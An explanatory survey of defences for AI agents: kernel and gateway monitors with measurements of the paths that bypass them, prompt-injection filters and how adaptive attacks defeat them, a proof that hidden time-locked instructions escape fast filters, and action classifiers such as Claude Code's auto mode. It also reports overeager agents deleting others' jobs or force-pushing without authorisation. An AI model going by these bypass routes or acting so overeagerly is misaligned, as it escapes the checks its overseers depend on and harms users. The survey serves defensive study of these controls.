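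A policy engine inside the harness process works at almost the same point as the permission step, but it evaluates rules the operator has written in a policy language. Its location makes Anderson's second requirement harder to meet. Schneider assumes that the monitored program can't change the monitor's variables, which is hard to guarantee when the engine shares a process with some of the tools it checks.

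A runtime check can sit in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to make requests to the kernel, called system calls, to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a monitor there can cover scripts and child programs that the harness never examines. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks a single system call inside a running tool before it takes effect, while letting the tool's harmless operations go ahead.

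A kernel monitor can't tell what an agent's actions mean. A payment reaches the kernel as encrypted data on its way to the bank's server, so the monitor can identify the server but not the account that will receive the money. It could block all connections to the bank, but it can't enforce a rule such as "never pay an unlisted account".

To see how many real rules a kernel monitor could enforce, Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 software projects provide for coding agents. Language models sorted the rules, and people checked a sample. About 29% concerned a single operation, such as running a particular command, and 16% concerned an order of events or a flow of data. A kernel monitor could in principle enforce both groups. Another 38% depended on what was inside a file, and 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style. Many of the enforceable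 rules needed interpretation first. For example, somebody has to specify which command runs the tests before a monitor can enforce "run the full test suite before committing".

Sistla and colleagues avoid part of the problem by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system. Their monitor infers from the system calls what the command did, and keeps the results only if the policy allows them. It blocked every in-scope attack on two benchmarks for coding agents, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about files or networks, and attacks through databases and background services, which the monitor can block access to but can't trace internally. Both exclusions matter for the accounts agent, because its supplier register may well be a database, and paying a thief involves the same system calls as paying a supplier.

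### The guardscope measurements

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, and work out whether an action on each path would reach a check at each position. "Depends" in the table means the answer varies with how the company has connected the system.

| Path from decision to effect | Plain gateway | Harness permission step | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
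| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | No | Yes | No |
| Direct file or network operation by the harness process | No | No | Yes |
| Separate program that the harness runs and waits for | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection, not to a tool server | No | No | Yes |
| Request to a local helper program or database | No | No | Yes |
| Tool-server call over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool-server call through a child program's input and output | No | Yes | Yes |
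| Tool-server call over another local channel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job handed to a scheduler or system service | No | No | Depends |
| Program that keeps running after its call has returned | No | No | Yes |
| Model output that the harness acts on without a tool call | No | No | Yes |
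| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | Yes |

Toyoda and colleagues consider eight placements, one of which is a harness with no control. The plain gateway checks one path, the permission step five, and the kernel 13. A policy engine inside the process checks the same five paths as the permission step, and so does a permission step combined with a gateway. In another placement, the company keeps the gateway and blocks all other network traffic, which prevents direct connections but adds no checks. If the company also routes its local tool servers through the gateway, the gateway checks three paths.

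Every check placed above the kernel misses five paths: direct operations by the harness process, local helpers, scheduled jobs, programs that outlive their call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Schneider showed that several monitors together enforce all of their separate rules, but combining these checks still misses actions that reach none of them. Even so, gateways are the largest group among the deployed systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified.

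The counts don't show how much of an agent's activity each path carries. If every tool is on an HTTP server and the agent can't run programs, the gateway's single path may carry nearly everything the agent does. The list of paths is also open to argument. Toyoda and colleagues drew it up in discussion with two AI models and don't prove that it is complete. Their example of direct operations, which the permission step supposedly misses, is the built-in file tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But they also say that this path includes a tool call, so a permission step could check that call even if it never observed the write to disk.

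To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues built all eight placements and ran the same 15 actions on each. The actions covered only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls to child programs, direct operations and direct network connections. Their software fed a fixed script to a real harness, with no language model involved, so every run attempted identical actions. Before each run, the software confirmed that the control would refuse a forbidden action. A separate sensor in the kernel then recorded what happened, and they verified the control's own log against that record. They classed an action as checked if the control evaluated it, prevented if some other mechanism blocked it, and bypassed if it took effect without either.

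The results matched the analysis for the types of action tested. With a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, only the HTTP tool calls produced decisions. Blocking other network traffic prevented two direct connections. The gateway combined with the harness's permission step checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect without any check. A second harness gave the same counts with the gateway alone.

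A kernel monitor could in principle check all 15 actions across the four tested paths, but in the kernel run ActPlane, the monitor that Zheng and colleagues developed, checked only seven. It allowed six of them and stopped one, an attempt to start a program. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message because it had no hooks (points in the kernel where a monitor attaches its own code) that covered them. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues mention trying.

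The permission step and ActPlane missed almost entirely different actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15, which supports Toyoda and colleagues' advice to combine a control in the harness with one in the kernel. However, the researchers did not test the two together, and most of the table, including every "depends", rests on analysis alone. They also measured only whether a control evaluated an action, not whether it made the right decision. A control with a badly written policy may check a fraudulent payment and allow it.

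### A change the gateway never receives

Suppose the accounts agent makes payments through a gateway that enforces "never pay an unlisted account" by looking up each account in the supplier register. The register is a file in a shared folder, and the harness has a built-in tool for editing files. The agent reads the email about the supplier's new bank and takes two actions:

1. It replaces the old account number in the register with the new one. The harness process writes the change straight to the file, so no request reaches the gateway.
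2. It calls the payment tool. The gateway receives this request, finds the new account in the register and allows the payment.

The gateway has applied its rule correctly, and its log shows an ordinary payment to a listed supplier. *Agenra* describes the same weakness in its own design, where the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still get the wrong address if someone has compromised a directory. Blocking all other network traffic would not have helped, because the edit never used the network. A permission step that examined the edit could have checked the new number, but it could not have determined whether the email's sender was entitled to change it.

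A kernel monitor could not judge the number either, but it can enforce the simpler rule that no process belonging to the agent may write to the register. Ordinary file permissions can do the same if the agent runs under its own user account. Changes of bank details then go to a clerk, who can call the supplier on the phone number the company already has.

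## Filtering text for injected instructions

A text filter checks emails, web pages and other tool results before the harness adds them to the model's input, so the model never reads any hostile text the filter removes. Gateways, permission steps and kernel monitors act later, after the model has chosen an action. Developers can add a filter without changing the agent or retraining its model, which makes filters one of the easiest defences to deploy.

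### How the filters work

The smallest text filters are trained classifiers, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The harness passes each tool result to the classifier before the agent's model receives it, splitting long results into pieces. The classifier scores the text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text more likely to be an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, the harness drops the result, or stops the task and asks a person.

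Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, use a general-purpose language model as the filter:

1. The harness sends the tool result to the model and asks whether it contains a prompt injection. If it does, the model copies out the injected part.
2. The copy may differ slightly from the original, for instance in its spacing. Ordinary code therefore searches the tool result for the same words in the same order, allowing other characters between them.
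3. The code deletes the matching passage, and the agent continues with the rest.

This approach needs a capable model. GPT-3.5 did not recognize the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of the contaminated tool results. Adding a definition to its instructions cut the miss rate to 16% but raised the false-positive rate from 0.06% to 11%. With GPT-4.1, both rates were below 1%.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a model to remove injected instructions in one step. DataFilter receives the user's request and the tool result, and writes a cleaned copy of the result. To train it, they took about 19,000 texts, each paired with an instruction, and inserted an instruction from a different pair into each text. The model learned to reproduce the text without the insertion. The training set also included untouched texts to teach the model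 to leave harmless material alone.

DataFilter needs the user's request because harmless text can also contain instructions. One email in AgentDojo, for example, is a to-do list. An early version of DataFilter that did not receive the request stopped every attack in the benchmark, but it did so by deleting everything that resembled an instruction.

Another approach leaves the untrusted text in place but marks it so that the model gives it less weight. In a simple form, called spotlighting, the harness puts delimiters around each tool result and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's request after the tool result. Both methods work only if the model follows these prompts rather than the injected instructions.

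Wang and colleagues compared these defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. They ran four fixed attacks, and the table gives the highest attack success rate against each defence.

| Defence | Highest attack success rate | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 35.7% | 71.1% |
| Spotlighting | 32.1% | 77.3% |
| Sandwich prompting | 21.8% | 82.5% |
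| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% |

DataFilter had the best balance of the two scores, but its own developers ran the comparison. They also had to rebuild PromptArmor because Shi and colleagues had not released its code. Shi and colleagues report a better result for PromptArmor, which cut the attack success rate from 54.5% to zero with GPT-4.1 as both agent and filter.

The right-hand column is also uncertain. AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks, and GPT-4o's answers vary between runs, so a few chance failures can move a score by several points. In the table, the agent scores ten points lower with Prompt Guard 2, but *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found that the same classifier would interrupt only about 2% of the tasks.

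### The same words from a supplier and a thief

A filter that reads only the text can't reliably distinguish an honest email about a change of bank from a fraudulent one, because the two can have the same wording. Suppose real suppliers and thieves send the accounts agent identical messages. The filter flags that message with some probability *q*, whoever sent it, so its false-positive rate on these emails is *q* and its miss rate is 1 − *q*. The two rates always add up to 100%, so better training can lower one only by raising the other.

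Real emails are rarely identical, and a filter could also check the sender's address. But the address is only evidence of where the message came from, so it doesn't help if the thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox.

Giving the filter the user's request would not help much either. If the user asked the agent to pay this week's invoices, an injected change to a supplier's account number would still be relevant to that request. Liu tested two language models as judges, giving each the user's request and a tool result and asking whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless results, they caught between 54% and 78% of injections in agents' tool results. The best of the trained classifiers did better without receiving the request.

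He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that defences should check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task. The defences they examined check whether a piece of text looks or behaves like an injection, which they consider the wrong test because the attacker controls that text.

Filters also flag harmless text that looks like an attack. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched the public web for known injection phrases and found that most matches were harmless. Many came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

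Shire and Kim (2026) measured the problem in *PIDS-Bench* using harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. One detector flagged about a third of these prompts, despite an F1 score above 0.98 on its own test set. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect.) Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the detectors they had trained and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the harmless prompts.

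Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false positives on prompts written in the same way as the additions, but left many on prompts from public collections. The test set was deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate of a third is not an estimate for ordinary use. The rate could be closer to a third for an agent that works for a security team and reads such text every day.

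### When attacks are rare

Suppose a company's agents receive 100,000 tool results a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a filter has a miss rate and a false-positive rate of 1% each. On average, the filter catches 9.9 of the malicious results but also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

If *p* is the share of results that are malicious, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is:

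*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Catching all ten malicious results would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Liu measured false-positive rates on the kind of text that agents receive. He replayed the correct tool calls for the tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, the second of which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. No attacks were present, so every result was harmless. Across fifteen detectors, the rates ranged from zero to more than 90%. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the harmless results in AgentDojo. It would have interrupted 69% of the tasks, because a task has several tool results and one false alarm is enough to stop it.

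The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged nothing in either benchmark. But the two sets together contained only 1,872 harmless results, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.16%. At 100,000 harmless results a day, a rate that high would produce about 160 false alarms daily. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 harmless results without a false alarm.

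Results on real email are similar. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which collected attacks through a public challenge, reports results for four defences on 1,000 emails from Enron, a former energy company. A text classifier flagged none of them, while the other three flagged 4.0% to 5.7%. At 5%, the accounts agent's 2,000 supplier emails would produce about 100 false alarms a month.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem with detectors that judge an agent's whole run rather than a single text. One detector had an area under the curve of 0.879, but when 2% of runs were under attack, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. The share of its alerts that were true was 11.7% when the harmless runs in the test were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult.

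How rare injections are depends on where the agent reads. Google searched Common Crawl, which takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages, for known injection phrases. It then had its Gemini model classify the matches and checked the results by hand. It found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and others to delete the reader's files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the number of pages.

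*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. If an agent read 100,000 random pages a day, it would meet about one injection, while a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Attacks are rarer still, because the count includes directives that protect a site's content or detect AI bots. But injections are becoming more common. If malicious ones kept growing by 32% every three months, they would be ten times as common after about two years.

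These figures do not apply to a company's inbox. An attacker can email a chosen target as often as he likes, whereas a planted web page can only affect agents that visit it. Google's study also excluded most social media and could only find injections that resembled known ones. A company would need to estimate its own rate, which is difficult because the attacks its filter misses do not appear in the filter's log.

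### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Most published miss rates come from static benchmarks, whose attacks were fixed before anyone chose the defence. Scores on one static benchmark may not even carry over to another. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless items, then counted the injections it caught. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections on BIPIA, a benchmark with attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers about code, but 2% of those on AgentDojo.

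The training data helps explain the gap. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu later hid in τ-bench's tool results, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks that used those 53 instructions and 56% of those that used the other nine, so having seen the wording did not help. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had no training data from either, but its developers had trained it on inputs like those an agent receives. It caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 38% of those in BIPIA.

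Defences perform even worse against adaptive attacks. A study by He and colleagues tested seven defences, including Prompt Guard, PIGuard, spotlighting and sandwich prompting, on an agent that used a small open model. Averaged across the defences, the best fixed attack against each one succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they describe as a "vulnerable subset". On a second small model, the rise was 11.5 percentage points instead of 20.1. The rise is still clear, and stronger attackers have produced much larger effects. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), those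 attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of attack against the defences in their comparison. A powerful language model repeatedly rewrote the injections and kept those that worked best. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases with no defence, 99% with spotlighting, 95% with sandwich prompting, 94% with Prompt Guard, 93% with PromptArmor and 83% with DataFilter. The attacker knew how each defence worked, which Wang and colleagues call unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

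How well a filter works depends a lot on how hard the attacker tries. Shi and colleagues also tested PromptArmor against adaptive attacks and reported that they succeeded 0.34% of the time, compared with 93% in Wang and colleagues' test. Shi and colleagues' attack was weaker, succeeding only 37% of the time against an undefended agent. The defences also differed, because Wang and colleagues rebuilt PromptArmor and changed its instructions.

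The gap is a reason to be cautious about adaptive tests run by a defence's own developers. For instance, He and colleagues trained models to check each action against the user's task, and report that six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.9% and 3.8% of the time on two models. These results are promising, but PromptArmor's looked even better before someone else tested it.

### A theoretical limit

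Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient filter can work, however well its developers train it. Their main theorem starts with any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. It states that there exist a language model and a source of hostile prompts such that:

- the hostile prompts can make the model produce harmful output; and
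- no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the hostile prompts from the innocent ones.

In the proof, an attacker hides an instruction inside ordinary-looking text. A language model writes by choosing at random among likely next tokens. If the attacker replaces the random numbers behind those choices with a scrambled version of the instruction, the text still reads like any other text from the same source. Someone who knows the method can work back from the text to the numbers and recover the instruction.

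To keep the filter from doing the same, the attacker locks the message in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. A standard puzzle uses a number *N* that is the product of two large secret primes. The solver has to square a number *x* again and again, *t* times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by *N*:

*x*^(2^*t*) mod *N*

The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The model in the proof has time for all *t* steps and then follows the hidden instruction. A filter that has to finish much sooner cannot detect that the text contains an instruction.

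The result therefore assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. Most importantly, it relies on a model that Ball and colleagues construct for the proof, which solves puzzles hidden in its input without any visible request to do so. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that any deployed model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but respond that weaknesses which seemed artificial have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

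Ball and colleagues go further and conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. For prompt injection, the theorem only partly supports that conclusion. It covers Prompt Guard, which is far smaller than the models it protects, but not a version of PromptArmor that uses the agent's own model as the filter. They object that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need checking. This objection is strong in their setting, where the model is not trusted, but weaker for the accounts agent, because the company trusts its model and distrusts the email.

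Ball and colleagues also consider filters on a model's output. For every language model, they construct a second one that runs in about the same time and gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model, but it depends on a definition of harm that the filter cannot evaluate. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

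### Checking replies for known secrets

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot would leak three secrets, including an access token, placed in its system prompt. A second language model tried to extract them for up to 500 rounds, sending ten messages per round and refining the most successful ones.

A text filter on the attacker's messages, which combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier, was the first defence to fail, after 39 rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself also failed eventually. One control that held was ordinary application code that compared each reply with the standing instructions and blocked any reply that repeated part of them. Deep and colleagues report that it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, though they also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks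 each, which would make 30,000.

Checking outgoing text for secrets is much easier than filtering incoming text for injected instructions, which an attacker can word in endless ways. The code only has to search for a short, known list of strings. It does not interpret the text, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. It also does not need to check who is asking, because nobody in the conversation has a right to the secrets.

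However, the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Deep and colleagues counted leaks with the same kind of text matching that the filter used. If the chatbot had paraphrased a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would probably have recorded no leak. They acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and which the paper recommends.

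The same check could keep the company's bank password out of the accounts agent's emails. The harness would have to apply it to every outgoing tool call, since an agent can leak a secret through a web request as easily as through a reply. The check would not stop a payment to a thief, because the thief's account number is not on any list of secrets.

### Filters as one layer

Developers do not claim that filters can solve prompt injection. OpenAI has said that the problem may never be fully "solved", according to h-ludens' *Indirect Prompt Injection*, a post on a personal blog. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre holds a similar view. Google writes that it continues to harden its models and expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. Wang and colleagues say that DataFilter cannot withstand the strongest adaptive attacks.

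The best argument for filters is that most attacks are not very strong. Google found that injections on the public web showed little sophistication, and Khodayari and colleagues found that a small number of recurring templates accounted for most cases. Trained classifiers are good at recognising wording they were trained on. On one benchmark, Prompt Guard cut the success rate of an attack with a conspicuous stock phrase from 38.6% to 0.1%, but without the phrase, the rate fell only from 34.4% to 33.8%.

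Filters are also cheap and fast. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to an AgentDojo task. Even a filter that a determined attacker can defeat takes time to get past, although this may not deter an attacker who can keep trying for free.

Adding more filters can help if they fail in different ways. Munirathinam found an attack that reduced one detector's catch rate from 100% to zero, while a combination of several detectors still caught all 20 examples. But the attack targeted only the single detector, and an attacker who knew about the combination could search for text that gets past it too.

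Combining filters also adds to the false alarms. If the accounts agent used the three defences that flagged 4.0%, 5.0% and 5.7% of the Enron emails and stopped whenever any of them raised an alarm, it would stop on between 5.7% and 14.7% of harmless emails, depending on how much the alarms overlapped. At 2,000 emails a month, that is between 114 and 294 emails. PromptArmor and DataFilter avoid some of this disruption because they delete only the suspicious passage and let the task continue. But they could wrongly delete an invoice's payment deadline or a corrected amount, and the agent would carry on without it.

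For the accounts agent, a filter is worth having against emails that contain overt commands to a machine, but a low score should not count as approval of anything the email claims.

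## Judging proposed actions

An action classifier is a model that judges whether a proposed tool call is acceptable, given what the user asked for. It runs after the agent's model has chosen an action and before the harness carries it out. In the case of the supplier's email, it examines the payment the agent proposes after reading the email, rather than checking the email for injected instructions as a text filter would. It can therefore stop an attack whose wording got past every filter, as well as harm that involves no attacker, such as an agent deleting files its user wanted to keep.

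A text classifier trained to detect prompt injections can do badly at judging actions. *Parallax* (2026) reports that one such classifier, tested on 50 harmless agent actions, labelled 14 of them as injections with full confidence. Those 14 were ordinary steps such as writing a file or sending an email.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates for the action classifier in auto mode, a setting in its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands and file changes one at a time. Auto mode makes most of those decisions itself. It began as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on four subscription plans would start in auto mode. A later version starts in auto mode on every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

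The classifier is mainly meant to catch honest mistakes and "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked an agent to cancel a job on a shared cluster. The agent searched for jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. The same check applies to prompt injection, because dangerous calls should be blocked regardless of their cause.

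Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without classification. So do actions covered by narrow permission rules that the user has written. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without classification, since the user can review them later through version control.
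3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and the launch of subagents, which are further agents that take on part of the task.

The classifier's prompt contains more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or sending internal data to outsiders. It also lists exceptions and describes the services the user trusts. The classifier checks a call against the rules, then against the exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. An action that merely helps with the user's goal does not count as authorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

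The decision has up to two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token meaning block or allow. If the answer is "allow", the call runs. If it is "block", the model reads the same input again, reasons at length and makes the final decision. Most calls pass the first stage, so the system rarely needs the longer reasoning.

| Version | Harmless calls wrongly blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
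|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks a call only if it fails both stages, so the second stage can release a call that the first stage flagged but can't catch one that the first stage allowed. It releases about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, along with about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. In a long session with 100 harmless calls, the first stage alone would wrongly block eight or nine. With both stages, the chance of at least one wrong block is about one in three, if errors are independent.

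The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it corresponds to nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% rate cannot come from a single count of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic does not explain it.

The sample also has two biases that could make the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic tuned the classifier's first stage on these same actions. And each action was included because an employee had refused it or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

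In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a forced push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

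*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that weakness with 128 requests about running and deploying software. Machine Heart's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. This is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers made the requests deliberately ambiguous. Part of the problem lay outside the classifier. Machine Heart reports that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits in the second tier, which never reached the classifier.

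### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else, including the agent's messages and tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. For example, an overeager agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the classifier might accept that claim. Anthropic also removes tool results, which protects the classifier from prompt injection because hostile text usually arrives in them. If a web page causes the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't see the page, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent anywhere.

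Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on the overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Subagents are harder to check because they take their instructions from the main agent. Those instructions appear in the subagent's transcript where the user's messages would normally be, so any task looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's real request is still available for comparison, and can refuse the launch. It checks again when the subagent finishes, reviewing everything the subagent did in case it read hostile text along the way. If it finds a problem at this stage, the harness adds a warning to the subagent's results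 but still delivers them. For example, if an attacker had hijacked the accounts agent's research helper, the accounts agent would still receive the helper's false address, with a warning attached.

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic reports that none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

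The same test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, an automatic reviewer that must approve actions in Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, not against either company's reviewer, so a determined attacker might do better. Willison (2026), a software developer who has long written about prompt injection, responded that he would like more independent confirmation of the perfect score.

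### Human approval

Auto mode replaces a person clicking "approve", and people miss dangerous commands too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but the company also suspects approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

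To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were joining a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

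The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain this decline, but Anthropic does not say how it chose when each tester would face the dangerous command, so the people tested late may have differed from those tested early.

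Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to support a change to its own product. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and they did not know the systems as a developer knows their own. The study therefore cannot show how often an attentive owner of a production database would catch a dangerous command. It also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas the classifier is known to be weak at working out what a user has authorised. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands each side refused in the study, so the comparison is incomplete.

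Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

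Human approval still has some use. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently read some requests with care, although they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some customers who do. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each call by hand when a session can affect live infrastructure, and one at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Likewise, a clerk who approves only changes of bank details is more likely to read them than one who approves every payment.

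### AlignmentCheck and AgentTrust

Meta's open-source guardrail system, LlamaFirewall, includes an action classifier called AlignmentCheck. It gives a language model the user's request, the agent's reasoning and actions so far, and the latest action (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*). The model then checks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set.

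Like auto mode, AlignmentCheck hides tool results from its judge, but it shows the judge the agent's reasoning. Chennabasappa and colleagues argue that this helps because agents often state their motives. For example, a hijacked agent may write that it is transferring money because a website told it to. Anthropic's tests suggest that including the reasoning does more harm than good with overeager agents, which produce sincere but wrong justifications. The reasoning may be more useful against injection, but it can also carry an attacker's text to the judge, since an agent can repeat hostile text in its reasoning. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to manipulate the judge too, and suggest scanning the judge's input with a text filter first.

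With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of hijacked actions on Meta's own benchmark, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Much smaller models raised far more false alarms. On AgentDojo, the Maverick version cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, a loss of nearly one in ten of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The test replayed recorded runs with a single fixed attack, so it did not measure how the judge performs against attackers who adapt to it.

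*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) checks proposed actions with ordinary code before any language model judges them. The code undoes common tricks for disguising commands, then applies 170 fixed rules and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A "block" from the rules is final. In the combined version that Yang tested, a language model judges every other action, and the stricter of the two verdicts applies. If the model is unavailable or its answer is unreadable, the verdict is "review", so a technical failure does not count as approval.

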